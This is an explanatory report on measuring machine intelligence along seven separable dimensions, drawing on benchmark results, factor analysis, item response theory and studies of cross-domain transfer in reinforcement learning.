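# Dimensions of machine intelligence: transfer, sample efficiency, robustness, planning, world modelling, embodiment and autonomy

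## The seven dimensions and what it means for them to be separate

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Zhang and colleagues had the same model control a pair of simulated robot arms. It completed 22.5% of the tasks and almost none of those that required precision.

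Machine intelligence is the capacity of computer systems to do things that would take intelligence in a person. It is often uneven across abilities, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy contrasted it with the human brain, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem solving improve together from birth to adulthood. If machines don't develop that way, one overall score hides the differences between their abilities. The alternative is to score several abilities separately. Seven candidates are transfer, sample efficiency, robustness, planning, world modelling, embodiment and autonomy. Each is a dimension (or axis), meaning an ability that has its own scale and can, at least in principle, rise without the others rising.

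### How models learn and how people test them

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, when a program adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions over an enormous body of text. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this process at a scale small enough to follow, using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop. The first 16 symbols record the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that slides into the gap, and a full stop ends the sentence, so a model that learns to continue such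 sentences is in effect choosing moves.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A model can also learn from examples or instructions in its prompt, the text that a user gives it, without any change to its internal numbers. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's input. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine with the full breadth of human ability), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only during training or in context. They think a truly adaptive system would have to keep learning and retain what it learned.

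A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score means little if the answers were in the model's training data, so careful testers use held-out tests, whose tasks they keep out of that data. Burnell and colleagues want such tests to stay private and an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, and changing it can greatly change a score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations, and that run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). So a score measures the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues accept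 this and recommend testing the whole system, though they concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### What each dimension measures

Transfer is the gain on one kind of task that comes from training on a different kind. To measure it, a researcher tests a learner on task B with and without earlier training on task A, and subtracts:

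transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without that training)

Training on some tasks can transfer little to others. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model practised two robot tasks and was then tested on a benchmark of 42. It succeeded in 1 of 540 attempts before the training and 21 afterwards, but 15 of those 21 successes were on the two tasks it had practised. On the other tasks, successes rose from one to six, a small gain confined to two tasks.

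Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A researcher fixes the level, such as solving nine out of ten new 15-puzzle boards, and counts the training examples the learner uses to reach it. It is hard to decide where the count should start. ARC Prize's comparison counts actions inside each game, and by that measure Astra beat the median tester. The comparison leaves out what Astra read in pretraining and what the tester learned growing up.

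Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs, opponents or conditions change, or when the same task is repeated. The measure is the drop from the ordinary score to the score under the change. Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam tests the most modest form of robustness. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it uses 544 elementary text and image prompts to test whether a model gets such things right every time. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when a single correct answer over repeated tries was enough. When every try had to be correct, the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Scores drop under the stricter rule because a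 model that is right with probability *p* on each independent try is right on all of *k* tries with probability *p*^*k*, so 99% reliability on one try becomes about 90% over ten.

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The usual measure is the share of problems for which a system produces a valid plan. A plan is valid if the rules allow every step and the last step reaches the goal. In the 15 puzzle, a short program can check that each tile is next to the gap when it is moved and that the final board is in order.

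A world model predicts how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Tests of a world model measure the accuracy of its predictions, for example by giving a system a board and a move, asking for the resulting board, and counting the correct answers. Some world models are explicit. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, which a person can read and check. If a model only outputs moves, those moves alone don't show whether it is tracking the board internally.

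Embodiment is perceiving and acting through a physical or simulated body, and its measure is the share of physical tasks completed. The 22.5% above comes from RoboDojo, whose simulated half has 42 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot with three cameras. For the half on real robots, *RoboDojo* (2026) lists human teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, as a reference. This is useful because if a skilled person fails with the same arms, the hardware may be at fault. Using a computer does not count as embodiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, but it did so with keyboard and mouse commands, which don't require controlling a gripper.

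Autonomy is how long and how reliably a system pursues a goal without human help. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account that its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a working operating system. That result is remarkable, but it doesn't establish a time horizon, because the eight days are the model's running time rather than a human's working time, and one success doesn't give a success rate over many tasks.

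Autonomy, or how much freedom a system is given, is also separate from the other dimensions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes telling Fable to launch a business that would take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The instruction was very broad, but Mollick stopped the experiment at a demonstration, so nobody learned whether Fable could have kept the business going.

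### A working list, with overlaps

The seven dimensions are a working list. No experiment has shown that machine intelligence divides into exactly these parts, and other researchers divide it differently. Burnell and colleagues draw ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience, including perception, attention, memory and social cognition, and call the result a starting point. They place planning under "executive functions" and motor control under "generation". They treat variation between repeated attempts as a source of measurement uncertainty, while this report counts it as a lack of robustness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists things that current models lack, including metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, common sense and an understanding of other minds, none of which is among the seven.

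The seven dimensions also overlap. Planning usually uses a world model. For example, choosing a good move in the 15 puzzle requires knowing what the board will look like afterwards. Autonomy depends on robustness, because an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Some tests also combine abilities on purpose. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) requires an agent to explore, infer the goal, build a model of the environment and plan, so a researcher cannot tell from a low total score which of the four went wrong.

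### Three senses of "separable"

Two abilities are separate by definition if a researcher can describe and score one without the other. Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory in this way. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a learning failure, while one that takes in a fact and later loses it has a memory failure. This is a weak standard, because adding even numbers and adding odd numbers also meet it, and nobody expects to find a system that can do only one.

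Statistical separation is a stricter standard, which requires that scores not rise and fall together across many systems. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports a good example from the mathematics benchmark SOOHAK. Its 64 contributors wrote 340 problems at graduate and research level and 99 flawed ones that have no proper answer, where a model earns credit only by naming the flaw. Among the models tested, all since superseded, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved the most research-level problems (30%), while GLM-5 caught the most flawed ones (just under 50%). Results of this kind depend on which systems are compared, though. If a sample includes both very weak and very strong models, nearly all scores will seem to rise together. This is one reason researchers disagree about a general factor, a single statistical quantity that explains much of the variation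 in scores across many tests.

Two abilities are causally separate if someone can change one while the other stays fixed. Correlations can neither establish this nor rule it out. Two abilities may rise together across models, for example, merely because developers train for both. SOOHAK also provides partial evidence of causal separation. Larger models and longer reasoning raised the solving rate almost linearly but did not reliably improve the detection of flawed problems.

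Researchers also look for causal separation inside the network by tracing circuits, which are the sets of internal components that carry out a given task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that draw on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that draw on different ones. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. Both results make it plausible that an intervention could alter one of these abilities alone. But none of the seven dimensions is a subject area like arithmetic, so we can't assume that planning and robustness,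 for example, are as clearly separated.

### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which a system is strong on one ability and weak on another. A double dissociation adds a second system with the reverse pattern. The figures here are made up:

| | Planning: valid plans per 100 problems | Embodiment: robot tasks completed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 |
| System B | 40 | 70 |

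System A alone is a single dissociation, which may have arisen because the robot tasks were harder. Task difficulty alone cannot explain the results once System B is included. If a single underlying quantity determined both scores, and more of it always raised both, the system with more of it would lead in both columns. Neither system does, so at least two quantities must affect the scores, leaving aside measurement noise. The table does not show how important the second quantity is, or that the two abilities use different machinery, since the makers of System B may simply have trained it on robots.

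By this standard, Astra's results on games and robot arms are only a single dissociation, and a weaker one than they look. Its score of 22.5% was low but still higher than that of every pretrained robot-control model on the RoboDojo leaderboard at the time, as *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* notes, so none of those models could show the reverse pattern of being better at robot control and worse at games. Fable 5.2 has since reached 64.9%, against 29.8% for Astra in the same comparison, and Hindustan Times reports that it is ahead of most systems built to control robots. This suggests that a few are still ahead of Fable. If one of them does worse than Fable at unfamiliar games, the double dissociation is complete.

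The method comes from the study of brain damage. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) explains in *Reading Without a Reader* that some patients lose the ability to read but can still write, while others show the opposite. Applying such findings to machines is risky. Saldaña Ulloa compared the internal codes that small, older language models use for input and output words, and found values of 0.23 to 0.35 on an index from 0 to 1. That is far above the level for unrelated codes but well short of a complete match, so two abilities that people can lose separately are partly linked in these models. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reverses the approach, comparing a model known to lack some component with data from patients with language loss to draw conclusions about how human abilities divide. This doesn't require a second system with the reverse pattern, but the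 findings are mostly about people.

Some researchers think one number is enough for machines anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed universal measure of general intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) also favour measuring how broadly a system performs, and doubt that a hidden trait called intelligence underlies the scores, but they warn against relying on the average alone. One system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, yet both can have the same average, just as systems A and B both average 55.

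## Benchmark scores: one general factor or several

An average score does not show whether the tests measure one ability or several, but the correlations between the tests can help show this. Psychologists have used factor analysis to look for a general factor in human test scores for over a century, and AI researchers have adopted the method.

### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose five models take four tests and get these hypothetical scores:

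| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Model 4 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Model 5 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The analysis first leaves out the robot column and calculates the correlation, a number from −1 to 1, between each pair of the other tests. Mathematics and science both have a mean score of 40. The mathematics scores differ from it by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the science scores by −10, −20, 10, 0 and 20. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 800. Dividing this by 1,000, the sum of the squared differences for either test, gives a correlation of 0.8. The same steps give 0.8 for mathematics and coding and 0.7 for science and coding.

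Next, the researcher supposes that a hidden factor F affects all three tests:

standardised score on a test = λF + e

F is the model's standing on the factor. The loading λ is the correlation between the test and the factor, and e is everything that affects this test alone, including luck. If the tests share nothing except F, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. That is enough to solve for the loadings. For mathematics,

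λ² = (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.7 ≈ 0.91

so the loading is about 0.96. For science and coding λ² is 0.70 and the loading 0.84. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores across models) that the factor accounts for. The average of the three is 77%, so a researcher would report one factor explaining 77% of the variance.

With three tests, a single factor fits these correlations exactly, because there are three correlations and three loadings to find. With more tests, one factor may not fit, and the researcher then adds factors until little correlation is left unexplained. Researchers often decide when to stop by using parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that are larger than those in the random tables.

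Adding the robot column lowers the average from 77% to 58%, because the robot test has exactly zero correlation with each of the other tests and so has a loading of zero. No second factor appears, because a factor is something that tests share and the table has no other robot test. The method instead puts robot skill into e along with luck. A real ability can therefore look like noise when only one benchmark in a collection measures it.

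Several studies below use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this amounts to assuming e is zero, so the components can reflect quirks of individual benchmarks.

### Item response theory

Factor analysis treats a score as a straight-line function of ability, which fails near the ends of the scale, since no score can exceed 100%. Item response theory, which comes from the study of exams, uses an S-shaped curve. With several abilities, the formula is:

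expected score = c + (1 − c)·σ(Σ aₖθₖ − b)

Here θₖ is the test-taker's level of ability k, and aₖ is how heavily the test draws on that ability. Σ sums over all the abilities, b is the test's difficulty, and c is the score expected from guessing. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

For example, a four-option test might have a chance score of c = 0.25 and a difficulty of b = 2, and draw on reasoning with weight 1 and knowledge with weight 2. A model with reasoning 2 and knowledge 0.5 has a weighted sum of 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Subtracting the difficulty leaves 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 0.80.

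A second model with reasoning 3 and knowledge 0 gets the same sum and the same 0.80, because its better reasoning makes up for its missing knowledge. Scoring that allows this is called compensatory. In non-compensatory scoring, each ability has its own curve and its own difficulty, and the formula multiplies the curves together. If both difficulties are 1, the first model's curves give 0.73 × 0.50, for an expected score of about 0.52, while the second model's give 0.88 × 0.27, for about 0.43. Compensatory scoring suits an exam in which some questions test knowledge and others reasoning, but it works much less well for a job that needs two abilities at once. For example, a robot that plans well still can't clear a table if it can't grip a cup.

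### The case for one factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. As in the small table, the 75% is the average of the squared loadings. Terminal-Bench had a loading of 0.83, although it is very different from a science exam and requires an agent to complete tasks on a computer's command line.

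Earlier work found similar results. Kearns reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into categories from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. In their best fit, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models.

The research group Epoch AI has built a widely used score on this regularity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model one capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

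score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This is item response theory with one ability and no guessing floor. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so on a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 2, the formula gives GPT-5 50% and GPT-4 about 11%. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version that Epoch AI keeps up to date, and Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

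A single number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also used it to predict the logarithm of each model's time horizon, the main measure of autonomy, which was not part of the fit. It accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. By the statistical standard of separateness, then, autonomy is not clearly a separate dimension from whatever ordinary benchmarks measure, at least across the models of those years.

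### The case for several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first factor analysis of language models, instead found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), the prediction of ordinary text (31%) and reasoning (17%). It covered 29 models, many from the GPT-3 generation, and 27 tasks. With so few models the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to be higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on text prediction (−0.50). A single underlying factor could not produce both results. Tuned models may also have differed from the others in further ways, so this doesn't prove that tuning was the cause, but it does suggest that developers can raise one ability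 while lowering another.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a later and weaker sign of a second factor, from a principal component analysis of the index data. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers and office software, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five lowest were all OpenAI's.

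The one-number formula's errors fit this picture. On the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires working with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Relative to their general level, the Claude and Gemini families show a double dissociation. The likely cause is what each company chose to train for, and the effect is small compared with the general component.

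ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is based on what each question demands instead of on correlations between scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for these demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five are branches of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, the classic puzzle that asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

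A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher than the one on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, reached 4.3 in natural science. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, and under non-compensatory reasoning its strong third ability cannot make up for that. For the actual predictions, they trained a separate program for each of 15 models to learn from the ratings which questions that model gets right.

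The program's predictions were good. The ADeLe Team measured how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the program scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks it had never seen. Across all 15 models, its scores on unseen tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks, but that figure seems to come from familiar tasks, and it measures ranking rather than the percentage of correct predictions.

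ADeLe also helps explain why studies of machine reasoning disagree. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which covers the version *Nature* published in April 2026, likewise concludes that both sides of the dispute are partly right, but about different levels of difficulty.

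None of this shows that models have 18 separate abilities. The scales separate the demands of questions by definition, and some of them rise together. The scale for learning and abstraction had correlations above 0.8 with two others. A program could also predict well largely by picking up how hard a question is overall. The profiles are better evidence for several abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training for long chains of reasoning raised logic, abstraction and, to the researchers' surprise, social understanding. If different changes to a model affect different abilities, a single quantity can't fully describe them.

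### People and models on one scale

The strongest evidence against a single number comes from comparing people with models on the same tests. Most people solve nearly all the abstract grid puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmarks but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have scored well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. The Epoch formula can't reproduce this double dissociation because, with positive slopes, whoever has the higher C scores higher on every benchmark.

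At the end of August 2026, researchers therefore extended the Epoch index to four abilities. They used the compensatory formula above and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that draw on it most purely:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Probably above the average person, below experts |
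| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since the scores come from older models |

The second row is less impressive than it looks, because GPQA Diamond favours broad knowledge and no person has read as much as a language model. Skilled people without the relevant training scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while experts scored 81% and the best model 95%. Models lose this advantage on grid puzzles, which require almost no knowledge.

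The evidence for the four axes themselves is weaker. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, about six per test-taker, and very different sets of axes fitted those scores equally well. At first, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different axes, so the researchers added two priors, which are assumptions built into the fit before the scores are used. The first was a strict requirement that experts be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that a committee be at least as good as each of its members. The second was a softer assumption that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Runs with only the first prior still produced different axes. Adding the second brought the runs into agreement, except in a version with three axes.

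Even in the final version, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly by ranking them much lower on the agentic axis. These four also placed the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence, while the other six placed them above. Both sets of runs fit the data equally well, so the scores are not enough to determine which is right.

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis. But the comparison included the human groups, whose scores a single axis was bound to predict poorly, so the gain doesn't show that four axes are needed to compare models only with one another. A non-compensatory version did not converge, which may reflect the sparse data more than how abilities combine.

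The fit also predates GPT-6 Astra. Its trend lines projected that models would reach expert level on fluid intelligence in spring 2027, and Astra has since needed fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Those puzzles differ from the ones used in the fit, and the median tester is not an expert, but the human lead in fluid intelligence may already be smaller than the fit suggests, or may have disappeared.

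Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and also be jagged, though the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness usually describes how they differ from people. Suppose every model is good at science and poor at grid puzzles, and the stronger models are somewhat better at both. One factor will capture the differences between the models' scores well, but every model will still have a profile that no person has.

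### Why the scores rise together

A large first factor would be less interesting if it mostly reflected progress over time. Newer models tend to be larger, have more training data and do better at nearly everything. If two abilities have nothing in common except that both improve over time, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date, the rule for loadings gives a correlation between them of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of real benchmarks, and the median was not much lower for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) than for those of the same kind (0.79). It warns that the range of release dates greatly affects these correlations. The time horizon data, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025.

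Kearns tested how much model size contributes to the correlation between task scores, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. Size therefore explains some of the shared variation, but much of it remains. The rest may reflect differences in the amount and quality of training data between models of equal size, rather than a deep general ability.

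In the same thesis, whether the models have one main ability or two depends partly on the scale used for the scores. On the raw scores, one factor dominated, with 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis found two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and the thesis presents the dominant factor as a stand-in for size that the new method removes. But the preferred analysis also converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. When Kearns made only this conversion, without taking account of size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the rescaling was enough to split the dominant factor.

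The measured factor structure also depends on which models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it works only on differences between models. Current models, for example, barely differ in their ability to write grammatical English. The measured structure can therefore change from one generation to the next even if the nature of the abilities does not. Random measurement noise also affects the results by weakening correlations. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that such scores contain a lot of noise.

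The choice of tests matters even more for the seven dimensions. None of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed involves a body or records how much data a model needed to reach its score, so they can't measure embodiment or sample efficiency. The small table did include a robot test, but no other test resembled it and it ended up in the noise term. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities rather than to how many abilities there are. A factor could explain all of the variance on ten tests even if every model failed at everything else.

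Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from clinical psychology. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as one would expect if there were a general factor. But one part, a set of abstract pattern puzzles presented as images, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

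Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on each separately because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark tables would look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the money developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might still improve performance on many other tasks. The two explanations could be tested by training a model on only one kind of problem, since its scores on other kinds should rise in the deep world but barely move in the contingent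 one.

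## Transfer: training on one kind of problem and testing on another

Researchers have run experiments like the one that could tell whether we are in Epoch AI's deep world or its contingent one, though only on fairly small open models. They make several copies of one model, train each copy with reinforcement learning in a single domain, such as mathematics or logic, and then test every copy in every domain. The results form a grid, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal shows how much training in a domain improves performance in that same domain, and the other cells show transfer. All the copies share the same pretraining, so differences between them come from the added training.

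### A grid of four domains

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each. The model has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and had previously only been pretrained. The science test was GPQA, and the logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

Some tests are easier to improve on than others, so raw gains can mislead. A transfer ratio corrects for this:

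transfer ratio from A to B = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B)

A ratio of 1 means that training on A raised the score on B as much as training on B did, and a negative ratio means that training on A lowered the score on B. For example, science training raised the mathematics score by 20.8 points and mathematics training raised it by 25.7, so the ratio from science to mathematics is 20.8 / 25.7, or 0.81. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with ratios in brackets.

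| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 (0.33) | 9.0 (0.12) | 3.8 (0.14) |
| Science | 20.8 (0.81) | 27.3 | 3.6 (0.05) | 2.3 (0.09) |
| Logic | 24.2 (0.94) | 13.4 (0.49) | 76.6 | 3.4 (0.13) |
| Puzzles | 18.2 (0.71) | 18.5 (0.68) | 12.8 (0.17) | 26.7 |

Performance on mathematics improved whichever kind of problem the model was trained on, while performance on logic and puzzles improved little without training on those problems. Training on logic greatly improved mathematics, as in Epoch AI's deep world, but training on mathematics did little for logic, as in its contingent world, so the results fit neither world well.

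Mathematics training added 9 points to both science and logic, and the ratio for logic is lower only because training on logic directly raises logic scores so much. The ratios also depend on the starting scores. After the first training step, the copies' mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, although the copies had barely begun to differ. The ratio from logic to mathematics falls from 0.94 to 0.79 when gains are measured from the average of those scores.

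On GPQA, the science test, the copies started at 8% to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they often failed to give an answer the grading program could read. The copy trained on mathematics gained 9 points but finished at 19.6%, still below guessing, so its gain may reflect better-formatted answers more than better scientific reasoning.

### Gains and losses in other studies

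Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer across six domains with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems per domain. Training in other domains improved scores in mathematics, code and science, but mostly did not in logic, questions about tables, or simulation (predicting a program's output without running it). The pattern was very similar at both sizes. The researchers continued each training run until its score levelled off, so that the model had time to learn the answer format.

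Within mathematics and coding, easier tests also gained more from training in other domains than harder ones. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly hard mathematics problems, instead of a mixture, raised its score on the AIME competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found a similar loss. Mathematics training raised a 7-billion base model's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%. The coding average combines a 12-point rise on one test, HumanEval, with a 26-point fall on another, MBPP. Much of the puzzle gain came from Zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what from a list of clues. The base model rose from 0.3% to 21.5% on these, but an instruction-tuned version fell from 31.5% to 29.7%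 after the same training. The base model's gain on Zebra puzzles may therefore come largely from learning to answer properly. The transfer to knights and knaves puzzles looks more real, since both versions improved by 9 points or more.

Some transfer is hard to predict from the subject matter. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on text-based games, and its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6%. In a separate experiment, training on games raised the score on a game left out of training from 0% to only 3.3%. Training on games slightly lowered the score on ARC grid puzzles.

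The order of training also matters. In a separate evaluation by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. With the order reversed, it scored 77.8% on mathematics and 25.4% on science. Science training alone gave a science score of 38.3%, so the later mathematics training had undone much of what the model learned from science. Mixing the domains during training avoided most of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for one trained only on logic.

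### Does pretraining explain the pattern?

Both grid studies suggest the same explanation. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics and code, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out abilities the models already have in those areas. It contains far fewer logic puzzles, so the models have to learn to solve those through practice.

There is some good indirect evidence that a model's mathematics scores can rise without the training teaching it any mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat prompts, judged by a reward model (a network that scores the quality of answers), improved mathematics and code almost as much as mathematics training did. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or even wrong rewards raised mathematics scores. A gain in mathematics after logic training therefore doesn't show that logic taught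 the model any mathematics.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, disagree about simulation and find that it can gain a lot from training on another domain. They used models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and mostly the same data. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points. Training on mathematics, which was among the least useful domains to train on, raised them by only 5.0 points.

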